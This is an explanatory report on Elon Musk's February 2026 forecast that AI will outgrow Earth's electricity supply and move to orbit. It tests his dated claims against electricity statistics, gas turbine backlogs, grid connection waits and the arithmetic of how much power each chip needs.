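# Elon Musk's February 2026 forecast that AI will outgrow Earth's electricity supply and move to orbit

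## What did Musk say, and when should each part come true?

In February 2026 Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, forecast that within about three years the cheapest place to run artificial intelligence would be in orbit. He argued that companies make AI chips faster than anyone builds the power supply to run them. Musk made the forecast in a conversation of nearly three hours with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Collison released it as an episode of the interview series Cheeky Pint, and Patel published an almost identical transcript under the title *Elon Musk*. *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* (Ma, 2026) dates the conversation to Thursday 5 February, and a remark by Collison places it in Texas.

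Three days earlier, SpaceX had bought xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. The combined firm was reportedly worth $1.25 trillion and planned to go public within the year. Satellite Markets' *SpaceX Acquies xAI* (2026) reproduced much of Musk's announcement of the deal, and most of that text is about computing in orbit. SpaceX planned to build the satellites, launch them and rent out the computing, so Musk was forecasting demand for something his own company meant to sell.

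### Power, energy and satellites

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. A data center that draws one gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour of energy. A terawatt (TW) is a thousand gigawatts, and the United States uses about half a terawatt of electricity on average, a comparison Musk made several times. Musk estimated that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need roughly 1 GW of generating capacity, or about 3 kilowatts each. The chips alone draw much less, but the owner must also power networking and storage, add 40% for cooling on the hottest day of the year, and add another 20 to 25% so that some generators can stop for servicing.

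A power source's capacity factor is its average output as a share of its maximum output. Patel used 25% for solar panels on the ground, so 1 TW of steady supply takes 4 TW of panels, covering about 1% of the land area of the United States.

A data center can get its electricity from the grid or from a plant its owner builds beside it, called on-site power. A large grid connection begins with a study by the utility, which Musk said takes a year. xAI built its own gas turbine plant for Colossus 2, its data center in the Memphis area. After trouble with permits in Tennessee, it put the plant a few miles away in Mississippi.

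An orbital data center is one or more satellites carrying AI chips, solar panels to power them, and radiators, which are panels that shed heat as infrared light. SpaceX's *STARMIND* page, named after the planned constellation, lists the company's first design, AI1, with a wingspan of 70 meters and an average of 120 kilowatts for computing. That is about what one rack on the ground draws (a rack is a cabinet that holds 72 chips in Nvidia's current design). In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, van Berkel (2026) counts 8,000 such racks in a 1 GW data center, so matching one of these very large sites would take roughly 8,000 satellites.

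### The argument for moving

Patel first objected that moving to orbit would save on only a small part of a data center's cost. Energy makes up just 10 to 15% of the cost of owning and running one, Patel said. Most of the rest goes on chips, which are hard to repair in orbit.

Musk did not dispute the percentage but said the problem is getting electricity at all. AI chip output is growing roughly exponentially, while electricity output outside China is nearly flat. Utilities move slowly. A company that builds its own power plant has to wait for gas turbines, which Musk said had sold out through 2030, and high US tariffs keep out cheap imported solar panels. Orbit has no nights, seasons, clouds or atmosphere, so a solar panel there produces about five times as much electricity as one on the ground and needs no batteries.

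The speakers' own inputs support the figure of five. Constant sunlight multiplies the output of a panel with a 25% capacity factor by four, and avoiding the 30% loss that Musk attributed to the atmosphere raises the total to between five and six. Musk also said that solar power in space is ten times cheaper once one leaves out the batteries, but he gave no battery prices to support the increase from five to ten. He said the whole comparison holds only from "the moment your cost of access to space becomes low".

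Musk made two arguments and moved between them freely. The first is that builders will be able to add computing in orbit long after they have run out of ways to power it on the ground. The second is that a unit of computing will be cheaper in orbit. The first could be true without the second, because if power on the ground is scarce enough, a buyer might pay extra for computing in orbit. Most of the reasons Musk gave support the first argument, but the forecast with the famous date is about cost. On Patel's figures, free electricity alone would save 10 to 15%, so orbit would be the cheapest option only with further savings, enough to pay for the launch and the satellite as well.

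### The dated claims

Musk attached dates to several different things. The calendar dates below count from 5 February 2026.

| What Musk expected | Timing in the interview | Calendar date |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large AI clusters have chips they cannot turn on | "towards the end of this year" | End of 2026 |
| Electricity is what limits AI | "in the one year timeframe" | Until about February 2027 |
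| Orbit is the cheapest place to run AI | 36 months, "probably closer to 30" | August 2028 to February 2029 |
| Chips are what limits AI | three to four years | February 2029 to February 2030 |
| SpaceX has 100 GW of solar power and the chips to match (a goal) | "by 2030" | 2030 |
| SpaceX launches more AI each year than the total running on Earth | "five years from now" | About February 2031 |

In Musk's account, power is the limit on AI until SpaceX can put computing in orbit at scale, and chips are the limit afterwards. This change does not mean he expected electricity supply on Earth to catch up with demand. If the satellites come late, power should remain the limit for longer.

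Musk expressed different degrees of confidence in these claims, saying "mark my words" about the 30 to 36 months but calling the idle chips "my guess". The guess covered only large clusters, and he exempted China, where electricity output is growing fast. He also exempted the chips in Tesla's cars and robots, because owners can charge the cars and robots at night. He said US power plants can produce over 1,000 GW at peak, while average use is 500 GW, so there is room for much more use at night.

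The five-year claim compares the AI computing capacity launched in a single year with the total installed on Earth. Patel put the world's total at 20 to 25 GW, and Musk expected launches of at least "a few hundred gigawatts per year" by 2031. If capacity on Earth stayed near its present size, a fraction of those launches would satisfy the claim. But every gigawatt companies add on Earth increases the amount that must be launched, so the claim depends on Musk's forecast for growth on Earth as well as his forecast for rockets.

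The cost claim is the hardest to pin down because Musk spoke of the cheapest place "to put AI" without saying whether he meant to include training (producing a model, which takes months and requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly) or only inference (running a finished model to answer requests). He did say that most AI will be inference, so it seems fair to judge the forecast on whether a buyer in early 2029 can get inference for less from a satellite than from a new data center on the ground, counting every cost.

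### What the 36 months refer to

Musk's forecast of 30 to 36 months was about the cost of computing in orbit. Tesla North's *Elon Musk* (2026) carried the headline "AI Moves to Orbit in Just 30 Months", which turns a forecast about price into one about relocation. The claim that the grid will fail, or that the Earth will run out of electricity, in 36 months distorts the forecast further. Musk did say that people on the ground would "hit the wall big time on power generation", and then added that they already were. But he thinks the US grid has some 500 GW to spare at night, so he was not predicting its collapse. He was complaining that new supply arrives too slowly for very large, concentrated users.

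The merger announcement may be one source of the confusion. Briefly's *Elon Musk's SpaceX has acquired his AI company, xAI* quotes Musk as writing that AI's global electricity demand "simply cannot be met with terrestrial solutions". Readers can easily conflate that claim with a date he gave the same week. The power shortage on Earth and the affordability of orbit need separate tests, because either forecast could fail while the other comes true. Chips could sit idle in 2026 while orbit remains expensive in 2029, or launch could become very cheap while utilities keep up with demand.

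### What Musk conceded

Patel asked whether xAI's Colossus data center would run on solar power without the tariffs. Musk said that would be much easier, and that solar on Earth is "a good way to go", given time to find the land, get the permits and pair the panels with batteries. Collison then asked why Musk's companies could not make their own panels and install them in Texas or Nevada, and Musk replied that they were already expanding production as fast as possible. Two weeks earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Musk had made a stronger case for solar on the ground. According to the forum's transcript, he said that a square of solar panels 100 miles on a side could power the entire United States. That is about 0.3% of the country's land. Patel's ratio gives about 0.5% for the same supply, and there is plenty of land for either.

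The remaining obstacles are tariffs, permits and speed. They are real, but governments can change tariffs and permits, and all three make a weaker case for moving to orbit than a physical limit would. Musk's own plans are also evidence against a hard limit on Earth. SpaceX and Tesla are each working towards making 100 GW of solar cells a year, which Musk said at Davos would take about three years. At a 25% capacity factor, one company's yearly output would supply 25 GW of steady power on the ground, given enough batteries. By Patel's estimate, that is about as much power as all the world's AI computing uses.

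Musk's other concession was about chips. He wants to build a giant chip factory, the TeraFab, because existing manufacturers cannot make enough chips for hundreds of gigawatts a year. "I don't know how to build a fab yet," he said, and later that "we could just flounder in failure" and that success is not guaranteed. These warnings were about the factory, and he attached none to the 30 to 36 months. But the five-year claim depends on the chips, so the doubt applies to it too.

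### Earlier and later versions

Musk had been making the cost forecast for months, with different dates. He gave one estimate on 19 November 2025 at the Kennedy Center in Washington, on stage with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Saudi Arabia's technology minister. Invezz (2025) and Washington Examiner's *Musk plans Saudi data center as part of Trump strategy* both quote it. The December version is less well sourced, since it comes from a summary in TBPN Digest's *Space data centers could be cheapest AI inference within 3 years* (2025). Business Today's *The lowest-cost place to run AI data centres will be in space* (2026) gives 22 January as the date of his Davos appearance.

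| Date of statement | When orbit becomes cheapest | Calendar date |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | "perhaps" in four or five years | November 2029 to November 2030 |
| December 2025 | within three years | By December 2028 |
| 22 January 2026, Davos | two years, maybe three, "three at the latest" | January 2028 to January 2029 |
| 2 February 2026, merger announcement | 2 to 3 years | February 2028 to February 2029 |
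| 5 February 2026, interview | 30 to 36 months | August 2028 to February 2029 |

The latest date in Musk's forecast moved 22 months earlier in the nine weeks between November and Davos, then hardly changed. At Davos, Musk named no new result that would explain the shift. The argument there relied on Starship, SpaceX's large new rocket, becoming fully reusable. Musk hoped this would happen later in 2026 and expected it to cut the cost of reaching orbit by a factor of 100. The earliest date slipped by six months in the three days between the merger announcement and the interview, which looks more like loose talk than a revised estimate. In January, SpaceX applied to the US communications regulator for permission to launch the satellites and gave a vaguer date, "within a few years", according to Scientific American.

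Van Berkel dates the "2 to 3 years" statement to October 2025, which would mean that Musk began with a short estimate, lengthened it in November and then shortened it again. The date appears to be a mistake, because Van Berkel's reference for the quotation is SpaceX's post "xAI joins SpaceX", the merger announcement of 2 February 2026. Satellite Markets carries the same sentences under that date, and Fortune (2026) quoted the estimate the next day as something Musk had written on Monday.

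By June Musk was giving dates for launch volume rather than cost, in a video that Reuters' *Ahead of SpaceX IPO, Musk says AI satellites will use mostly existing* (2026) dated to 8 June, days before the company's stock offering. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026), Musk hoped to be launching computing at a rate of 1 GW a year by the end of 2027, 10 GW a year in two and a half years, and "maybe 100 gigawatts" in three and a half. Musk told viewers to take this with a grain of salt and called it "not a promise". The last date is the end of 2029, in line with the interview's goal of 100 GW by 2030, so Musk had not retreated on volume. Outsiders can check volume more easily than cost, but volume is weak evidence about cost, because a company with enough capital can launch 10 GW a year at a loss.

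The plans announced in August suggest a slower start. On its earnings call of 4 August, SpaceX (2026) said it expected to begin launching the Starmind satellites in 2027. In a post that month, quoted in OODA Loop's *SpaceX orbital data center launch moved up to 2027, Musk says*, Musk narrowed this to the fourth quarter, with "significant scale in 2028". To meet the June target, SpaceX would have to reach a rate of 1 GW a year, or more than twenty satellites a day, in the same quarter as its first launch. The schedule for the cost forecast is nearly as tight, with between eight and sixteen months from that first launch to the period in which Musk expects orbit to be the cheapest place for AI.

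## Is electricity supply flat while AI's demand grows?

Musk's premise about electricity was close to right for 2025, at least as a percentage. Outside China, the world used about 1.7% more electricity than in 2024, which fits the "slight increase" he allowed for. But because the total is so large, that increase came to 40 GW of steady supply, more than the about 30 GW that all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025.

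Energy statistics count electricity in terawatt-hours (TWh), and 1 GW running all year supplies 8.76 TWh. The 2025 figures below come from *Global Electricity Review 2026*, which Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues (2026) compiled for the energy think tank Ember. Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026) quotes their world total. The forecasts come from *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026), which the International Energy Agency (IEA) published in July. The totals for the United States and India are each country's solar output divided by solar's share of its generation, and the row for the world without China is the world figure minus China's.

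| | Electricity in 2025 (TWh) | Growth in 2025 | Forecast growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 31,779 | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| China | 10,573 | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| United States | about 4,500 | 3% | about 2% |
| European Union | 2,774 | 0.5% | 2% |
| India | about 2,100 | 2.4% | 7% |
| World without China | about 21,200 | 1.7% | about 2.7% |

Electricity use has been flat in the European Union and Japan, but not in India. The EU used less electricity in 2025 than in 2019, and Japan's demand did not change between 2015 and 2025. India's demand grew by 4.9% a year in the decade before 2025, and growth was slow in 2025 mainly because the summer was mild.

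The claim that electricity supply is flat is out of date for the United States. Demand rose by only 0.6% a year on average between 2015 and 2024, but by about 3% in both 2024 and 2025. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, expects more growth. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), released in November, forecasts that power companies will generate a record of almost 4,390 TWh in 2026, up 2.7%, and another 1.2% more in 2027. In January the agency had expected demand to grow by 1% in 2026 and 3% in 2027, according to RTO Insider's *EIA predicts strongest power demand growth in quarter century* (2026). The two forecasts measure slightly different things, but their growth rates for the two years are nearly swapped, so a single year's figure is not very reliable.

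Flat output is also weak evidence that supply cannot grow. Grids store little electricity, so power plants generate roughly what customers use, and output stays flat when demand does. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide for the research group Epoch AI, uses prices to judge whether limited supply or flat demand is the better explanation. Adjusted for inflation, US electricity cost between about 15 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour from 2000 to 2024, whereas a long shortage should have pushed the price up. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, replied to Musk that flat output is a policy choice, though he added that economics plays a part.

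Prices have since risen in some places. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale electricity cost 76% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Ostrovsky notes that some observers instead blame the regional grid operator's flawed forecasts, because prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many data centers.

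### How much power AI uses

The 30 GW figure comes from Epoch AI. It estimated how many AI chips the five largest makers had sold by the end of 2025, multiplied the number of each type by its maximum rated power, and multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and everything else in the building. The result is about equal to New York State's peak demand.

The figure is probably an upper estimate of what the chips draw, because it assumes that every chip is running at full power and counts chips on delivery, though some aren't switched on for months. The multiplier is also uncertain. In the notes to *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI itself puts a data center's total draw at roughly twice that of its chips. With a multiplier of two, the total falls to 24 GW, within the 20 to 25 GW that Patel gave in the interview.

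Data centers of all kinds use about three times as much. The Energy Institute, a professional body, estimates that they consumed 788 TWh in 2025, or 90 GW on average, according to *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026). That was 130 TWh more than in 2024, and the increase made up about 15% of the growth in world electricity demand. Other estimates are much lower. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* gives 415 TWh for 2024, while the Energy Institute's figures imply 658 TWh.

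The increase may be more reliable than the totals. An extra 130 TWh is about 15 GW of steady power, the amount AI would have added if its needs had doubled to 30 GW during 2025. The match is partly luck, because other kinds of computing also grew and chips do not run at full power all year, but it suggests the order of magnitude is right. Total US electricity demand also grew by about 15 GW that year.

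### Why computing grows faster than its power use

Musk was right that chip output is growing exponentially. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI put the growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold. These rates are for new sales. In November, the group published an estimate that the total computing capacity of AI chips had grown at nearly the same pace, 2.6-fold in a year.

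Electricity use grows more slowly than computing power because each generation of chips does more calculations with the same energy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year, with 1.6 times as many chips each year and each chip 1.6 times as fast. Their power needs doubled each year, so the power needed per chip, including its share of the building's use, rose by about 25% a year while chip speed rose by 60%.

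Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a somewhat faster improvement in efficiency, about 40% a year. Dividing the 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power by 1.4 shows that power needs grow about 1.8-fold a year. So AI's electricity needs double every 12 to 14 months, compared with nine months for its computing power. Musk leaves out these efficiency gains when he contrasts chips with electricity. Even with them, AI's electricity needs grow much faster than supply, which is growing by less than 10% a year in every large country.

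### Forecasts for 2030

Forecasters count different things, so their numbers look further apart than they are. *'Our future depends on it'* (2025) reports a late 2024 forecast by the US Department of Energy that data centers could use 6.7 to 12% of US electricity by 2028. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, gives the IEA's main forecast for data centers worldwide, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives a high forecast by RAND, a US research institute. The table converts the first two forecasts into average power.

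| Forecaster | What it covers | Year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy | All US data centers | 2028 | 33 to 60 GW |
| IEA | All data centers worldwide | 2030 | 108 GW (945 TWh) |
| Epoch AI | US AI data centers | 2030 | 100 GW |
| RAND | AI data centers worldwide | 2030 | up to 327 GW |

The IEA's forecast of 945 TWh for 2030 already looks low. If the Energy Institute's count is right, data centers are only 157 TWh short of that figure and, at the 2025 rate, would reach it in early 2027. Part of the gap between the two bodies' figures must come from how they count. The IEA's high and low cases for 2030 are within about 100 TWh of its main forecast. Ritchie explains that data centers take years to build, so construction already under way determines much of the demand in 2030. That is a fair reason for a narrow range, but the IEA made its forecast before much of the recent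 building boom.

Ostrovsky's guide projects 100 GW for the United States "if the trend continues", which is hard to reconcile with its statement that data centers' power needs double every year. The guide places a "large share" of AI's power demand in the United States but doesn't give a number. If that share is half, annual doubling would take US demand from 15 GW at the end of 2025 past 100 GW during 2028. Even RAND's 327 GW requires only about 1.6-fold annual growth from Epoch AI's starting point. All of these forecasts therefore assume, explicitly or implicitly, that growth slows.

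### Where the trend leads by 2029

If growth does not slow down, the world's AI chips will need about 175 to 240 GW by the end of 2028, just before the last date in Musk's cost forecast. The lower figure assumes that power needs grow 1.8-fold a year from the end of 2025, and the higher figure assumes that they double each year. By the end of 2029, the range would be 315 to 480 GW, and the upper end equals the average electricity use of the United States.

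IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that the world will add about 1,100 TWh of electricity supply a year through 2030, up from 700 TWh a year in the previous decade. That equals 126 GW of continuous power added each year, or about 377 GW over the three years. AI's demand would rise by 145 to 210 GW in the same period, which is 38% to 56% of the new supply.

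Supply is tighter outside China, which accounted for 59% of the world's growth in electricity demand in 2025. If China keeps that share, the rest of the world will add about 155 GW in three years. AI would need nearly all of that at the slower rate and much more than that at the faster one, leaving little or nothing for electric cars, air conditioning and factories. Some AI chips are in China, so AI would need slightly less power elsewhere than these figures suggest. This comparison still supports Musk better than his remark about flat output does.

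US supply also looks likely to grow more slowly than AI's demand. The EIA forecasts imply about 19 GW of additional steady supply across 2026 and 2027. Much of it should be solar, and NAM's *EIA* (2026), a bulletin from the US manufacturers' association, lists almost 70 GW of solar capacity due to come online in that period. If the US hosts half of the world's AI chips, their demand would grow by 34 to 45 GW over the same two years. The forecasts cover companies in the business of selling power, so they miss many of the plants that data center owners build for themselves. Those plants can fill part of the gap, but probably not most of it at this rate of growth.

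The gap may not open so wide, for two reasons. Growth in computing has already slowed once, from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, and a shortage of chips or money could slow it again. The supply figures are also forecasts of customer demand, and utilities and governments can plan for more. The IEA's forecast of 945 TWh implies that data centers will add about 10 GW of average demand a year between 2024 and 2030, while on the trends above, AI alone would add 24 to 30 GW in 2026. If utilities see orders on that scale and believe them, they will build more than they now plan, though perhaps not in time.

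### A limit on speed

Slow growth in electricity supply doesn't mean that the Earth is short of energy. Musk tends to conflate the two. He told Patel that "you can't scale very much on Earth" and cited both the slowness of utilities and the size of the Sun as support. Only some of his figures on these points are right.

Musk was right that the United States uses about half a terawatt on average. The Arizona Daily Star reports the official figure for 2025 as 4,195 billion kilowatt-hours, or an average of 479 GW. He was also right that launching 200 GW of computing a year would add as much power demand as the entire US uses every two and a half years.

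Musk's figure of over 1,000 GW for "actual peak power production" seems to be the combined capacity of US power plants. National demand peaks at closer to 750 GW, on hot summer days. The capacity total includes plants that aren't producing, such as solar farms at night, wind farms in calm weather and plants that are down for repair. According to Ember, the United States had 274 GW of solar capacity in 2025.

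The grid has spare capacity at night, but well under the 500 GW that Musk counted on. A data center that runs around the clock can use even less, because it also needs power at the busiest hour of the year. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could supply another 76 GW if data centers partly shut down when the grid is most strained, giving up 0.25% of their annual consumption.

Patel's claim about land holds up. One percent of US land is about 91,000 square kilometers, roughly a third of Nevada. Generating 1 TW there requires an average of 11 watts per square meter. Sunny parts of the country receive more than 200 watts per square meter averaged over day and night, and ordinary panels turn about a fifth of that into electricity, so panels would need to cover only about a quarter of the area. The assumed capacity factor of 25% is less well supported. It suits a good desert site, but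 Ember's figures for US solar output and capacity give about 16% for the whole country, rooftops included. At that rate, 1 TW of steady supply would take about 6 TW of panels instead of 4 TW. Either amount is roughly six to nine times the 647 GW the world installed in 2025, so the difficulty is in making and connecting the panels rather than finding land for them.

Musk's largest error was about the Sun. He said that a millionth of its energy would be roughly 100,000 times the electricity that civilization generates, "give or take an order of magnitude". The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a millionth is 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts. The world generated 31,779 TWh in 2025, an average of 3.6 × 10¹² watts. The correct ratio is therefore about 100 million, so Musk's figure was too low by a factor of 1,000, far outside his stated margin. He may have confused a millionth with a billionth, which would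 be about 100,000 times world generation.

The correct figure means that space offers even more energy than Musk said, but this matters little for the next few years. He was right that the Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy, which is some 170,000 TW, or nearly 50,000 times all the electricity people generate. Much of it falls on oceans and clouds, and solar panels lose most of what reaches them, but 1 TW for AI would still be a tiny fraction of the remainder. A physical limit on the Earth's energy would matter for the hundreds of terawatts that Musk wants to launch from the Moon one day, but it is not the reason a company struggles to find 1 GW in Tennessee.

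The constraint on Earth is how fast electricity supply can grow, which varies greatly between countries. China added 503 TWh of demand in 2025, equivalent to 57 GW of steady power and nearly twice what all the world's AI chips needed, while the United States added about a quarter as much. China's low-carbon sources alone grew by more than its demand. Ostrovsky thinks the US will probably keep up with its data centers, since energy costs little compared with chips and a company that can pay for the chips can usually pay for the power.

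That argument works better for the country as a whole than for a single site. The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, and Ostrovsky expects that training the most advanced models could take 10 GW by the end of the decade. The largest power plant in the United States can produce about 7 GW. Companies could spread the work over several sites, but each site would still need power by the time its data center is ready, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes only about two years to build.

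## What slows new power for data centers on Earth, and what gets round it?

A gigawatt-scale data center takes two years to build, but getting electricity to it often takes longer. The wait depends mostly on whether existing power plants and lines can serve the site. If they can, the company needs a utility's approval and very large transformers, which together take about three years. If someone has to build a large gas plant first, the power may not arrive until 2032.

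### From site to switch-on

Suppose a developer picks a site in December 2026 and asks the local utility for 1 GW. The utility starts with the year-long study that Musk described, in which its engineers check whether such a large user would destabilize the grid, because supply and demand have to match almost exactly every second. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, describe places where the grid changes so quickly that studies go out of date before engineers finish them. (They write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, and this Patel is Dylan, not the podcaster.)

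Many of the projects in the queue will never be built, because developers file requests with several utilities at once and keep whichever is granted first. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 GW, and 68% of them came from developers who did not yet control the land. Pandey and colleagues estimate that requests across the United States total roughly a terawatt, twice the country's average electricity use. Texas was receiving requests for tens of gigawatts a month in late 2025, but had approved just over one gigawatt in the previous year.

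The study may show that the utility has to strengthen its lines or substations, which takes several years. A new long-distance line in the United States commonly takes about ten years, so developers look for sites near existing lines.

The site also needs transformers to step the voltage down. In March 2026 the website Counting Atoms (2026) put the wait at 128 to 144 weeks, or about 2.5 to 2.8 years. Counting Atoms is not an authoritative source, but Siemens Energy, the German maker of turbines and grid equipment, has given a similar figure. Its finance chief said in August that lead times across the company were three years or more, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. The company plans to make about 50% more transformers and switchgear by 2030. Factories abroad can help sooner. In the first half of the year the American manufacturer GE Vernova (2026) took $800 million of US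 transformer orders that it will fill from plants around the world.

A region without spare generation also needs new power plants, which have their own queue for grid connections. The median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Any plant that burns gas also needs an air pollution permit, which can take a year or more even in Texas, one of the faster states.

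| Step | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Utility's study of a large new user | About a year |
| Large transformers | 2.5 to 3 years |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | 4.6 years (median in 2023) |
| Air permit for gas generation | A year or more |
| Large gas turbine ordered now | Delivery in about 2030 or 2031, then two years of construction |
| Small gas turbine | 1 to 3 years, then a few weeks to install |
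| Gas engine | 15 to 24 months |

Developers can overlap many of these waits, for instance by ordering transformers before the study ends. They can do less about the wait for a large turbine, because most of the construction comes after delivery.

### Are turbines sold out through 2030?

Musk's claim was premature in February 2026 but is now nearly correct. At the end of 2025, GE Vernova's gas turbine orders stretched into 2029, and its chief executive, Scott Strazik, expected it to be sold out through 2030 by the end of 2026, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. In July 2026, the company had 116 GW under contract and expected at least 125 GW by the end of the year. Strazik said that would leave it "mostly sold out through '30", with more than half of its 2031 production sold.

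GE Vernova makes turbines at a rate of 20 GW a year and plans to reach 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output rises steadily, the company will make about 113 GW from mid-2026 to the end of 2030. Demand has not eased. Phillips (2026) reports in *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group* that third-quarter orders were almost double those of a year earlier. The company's backlog for all products reached $197 billion, and in July it had expected to reach $200 billion during 2027.

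Siemens Energy had slightly more capacity left. After the quarter that ended in March, an executive told S&P Global that the company was "booked out" until fiscal 2028 and that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. Its finance chief said in Bloomberg's *Siemens Energy Sees Data Centers Driving Demand Into 2030s* (2026) that major parts of the business had sold out until 2030 and beyond, though that statement also covers grid equipment. By the end of June, the company's turbine backlog had grown from 60 to 69 GW, more than four years of output at the current 15 to 16 GW a year.

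Jaffe (2026) compares these backlogs with the 35 GW of large turbines on order at Mitsubishi, the third big maker. The comparison overstates GE Vernova's orders, because only 53 of its 116 GW are firm. The other 63 GW are reservations for production slots, and some of the customers holding them may drop out.

A data center owner can also get turbines sooner by outbidding other buyers, though this doesn't increase the world's supply. Only about 20% of GE Vernova's contracted capacity is for data centers, and most of the rest is for utilities and other traditional customers. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, told analysts that demand from US data centers had already led buyers with other uses for turbines to delay their decisions.

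Manufacturers are adding supply, and their plans have changed quickly. Utility Dive reported in October 2025 that Strazik saw no justification for going beyond 20 GW a year. Two months later GE Vernova's target was 24 GW, and by July it was 30 GW. Siemens Energy can make 35 large turbines a year and is adding capacity for 15 more. Both companies could spend more on expansion. GE Vernova doubled its share buyback program to $20 billion in October, and Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026) reports that Siemens Energy plans to buy back up to another €9 billion in shares. They have reason to be cautious, since the last American boom in gas plants collapsed soon after 2000.

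### Do three casting firms set the pace?

Musk said that a turbine maker can get every other part 12 to 18 months before the blades and vanes, and that only three companies cast them. The vanes direct hot gas onto the blades to spin them. The gas in GE Vernova's largest turbines reaches about 1,500°C, which is above the metal's melting point, so the blades need internal cooling channels. Manufacturers grow the most demanding blades as single crystals of a nickel alloy. An industry consultant told Hepher, Singh and Lampert of Reuters that a casting company "might have to throw away half or more" of its output.

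Reuters counts four major suppliers, while Musk counts three. Business Report's *AI boom spins up demand for turbine makers* names the four as Howmet, Precision Castparts, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters, but its list covers only Western companies. For single-crystal parts, a former Precision Castparts manager supports Musk's number. The manager said in In Practise's *Howmet Single Crystal Blades, AMZN Logistics, Synopsys & Cadence AI Risk* that three companies do most of this work and that Howmet and Precision Castparts have perhaps 80% of the market. Pandey and colleagues agree that blades and the ceramic cores used to make them are the scarcest turbine components.

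Casting capacity is growing slowly. Howmet expects its revenue from gas turbine parts to double to $2 billion in three to five years, according to Aluminum Market Update. Argus Media reports that makers of the special alloys will start up new capacity between late 2027 and 2030, and that power turbines will have to compete for it with aircraft engines and weapons. In September 2026 the engine maker GE Aerospace, now separate from GE Vernova, agreed to buy Consolidated Precision Products for $12 billion to secure its own supply. GE Vernova says it has secured significant supply chain capacity for its expansion to 30 GW. If so, limited casting capacity will slow the growth in turbine output but not stop it.

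SpaceX plans to cast turbine blades itself at a foundry in Bastrop, Texas. Musk claims in Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Builds In-House Foundry To Boost Gas Turbine Production* that this could bring turbines online up to 18 months sooner. That is a best case, because it would eliminate the entire delay he had blamed on the blades. SpaceX has relevant experience, since its rocket engines contain castings made from the same alloys in the same kind of furnace.

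Data centers can also get round the blade shortage by using gas engines, which Musk did not mention. These work like car engines but can be 14 meters long. They run at only 600 to 700°C, so manufacturers can make most of their parts from ordinary iron, steel and aluminum.

### How much generation a chip needs

Anyone who builds a private power plant has to decide how big to make it. Musk's figure of 1 GW for 330,000 GB300 chips comes to 3.03 kilowatts per chip, about twice the 1.4 kilowatts at which Nvidia rates the chip itself. His steps roughly reproduce the total:

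| Step | Kilowatts per chip |
|---|---|
| A rack of 72 chips at about 120 kW | 1.67 |
| Add 40% for cooling at the hottest hour | 2.33 |
| Add 20 to 25% for generators under repair | 2.80 to 2.92 |
| Musk's total | 3.03 |

Working backwards from 3.03 kilowatts gives 1.73 to 1.80 kilowatts of computing equipment per chip. That leaves a plausible 60 to 140 watts for storage and networking outside the rack.

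The cooling margin is generous for estimating energy use but less so for sizing a power plant. Google reports that cooling and all other overheads add only about 9% to the electricity its computers use, averaged over a year and across all its large data centers. But a private plant in Memphis has to meet demand in the worst hour of the year. Its turbines also produce less power in hot weather, which Musk's list leaves out.

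Musk's maintenance margin looks easier to cut. Multiplying the two margins assumes that a fifth of the generators are down during the hottest hour of the year, but operators normally schedule repairs for cooler months. Breakdowns still require some spare capacity, though less of it when the generators are small. With 20% for cooling and 10% for spares, each chip would need about 2.3 kilowatts, and 1 GW would run 430,000 chips instead of 330,000.

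A site on the grid does not need its own spare generators, because all the grid's customers share the reserve. Under Musk's other assumptions, such a site needs 2.4 to 2.5 kilowatts per chip. His figure therefore describes a site that generates its own power, where 1 GW of generation supports a little under 600 megawatts (MW, a thousandth of a gigawatt) of computing. Van Berkel's figure of 8,000 racks per gigawatt counts only the power used for computing. Comparisons between orbit and the ground that mix the two measures can be off by a factor of 1.7.

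### How xAI powered Colossus

In 2024 xAI built the first Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis, in four months. No utility could connect it that fast, so the company brought in generators on trucks. It rented 16 MW turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which let it avoid the wait for new ones from the factory, and added 34 truck-mounted gas engines from VoltaGrid. Workers can set up such machines in weeks. By the end of 2025 xAI had more than 500 MW of turbines near its data centers, according to Pandey and colleagues.

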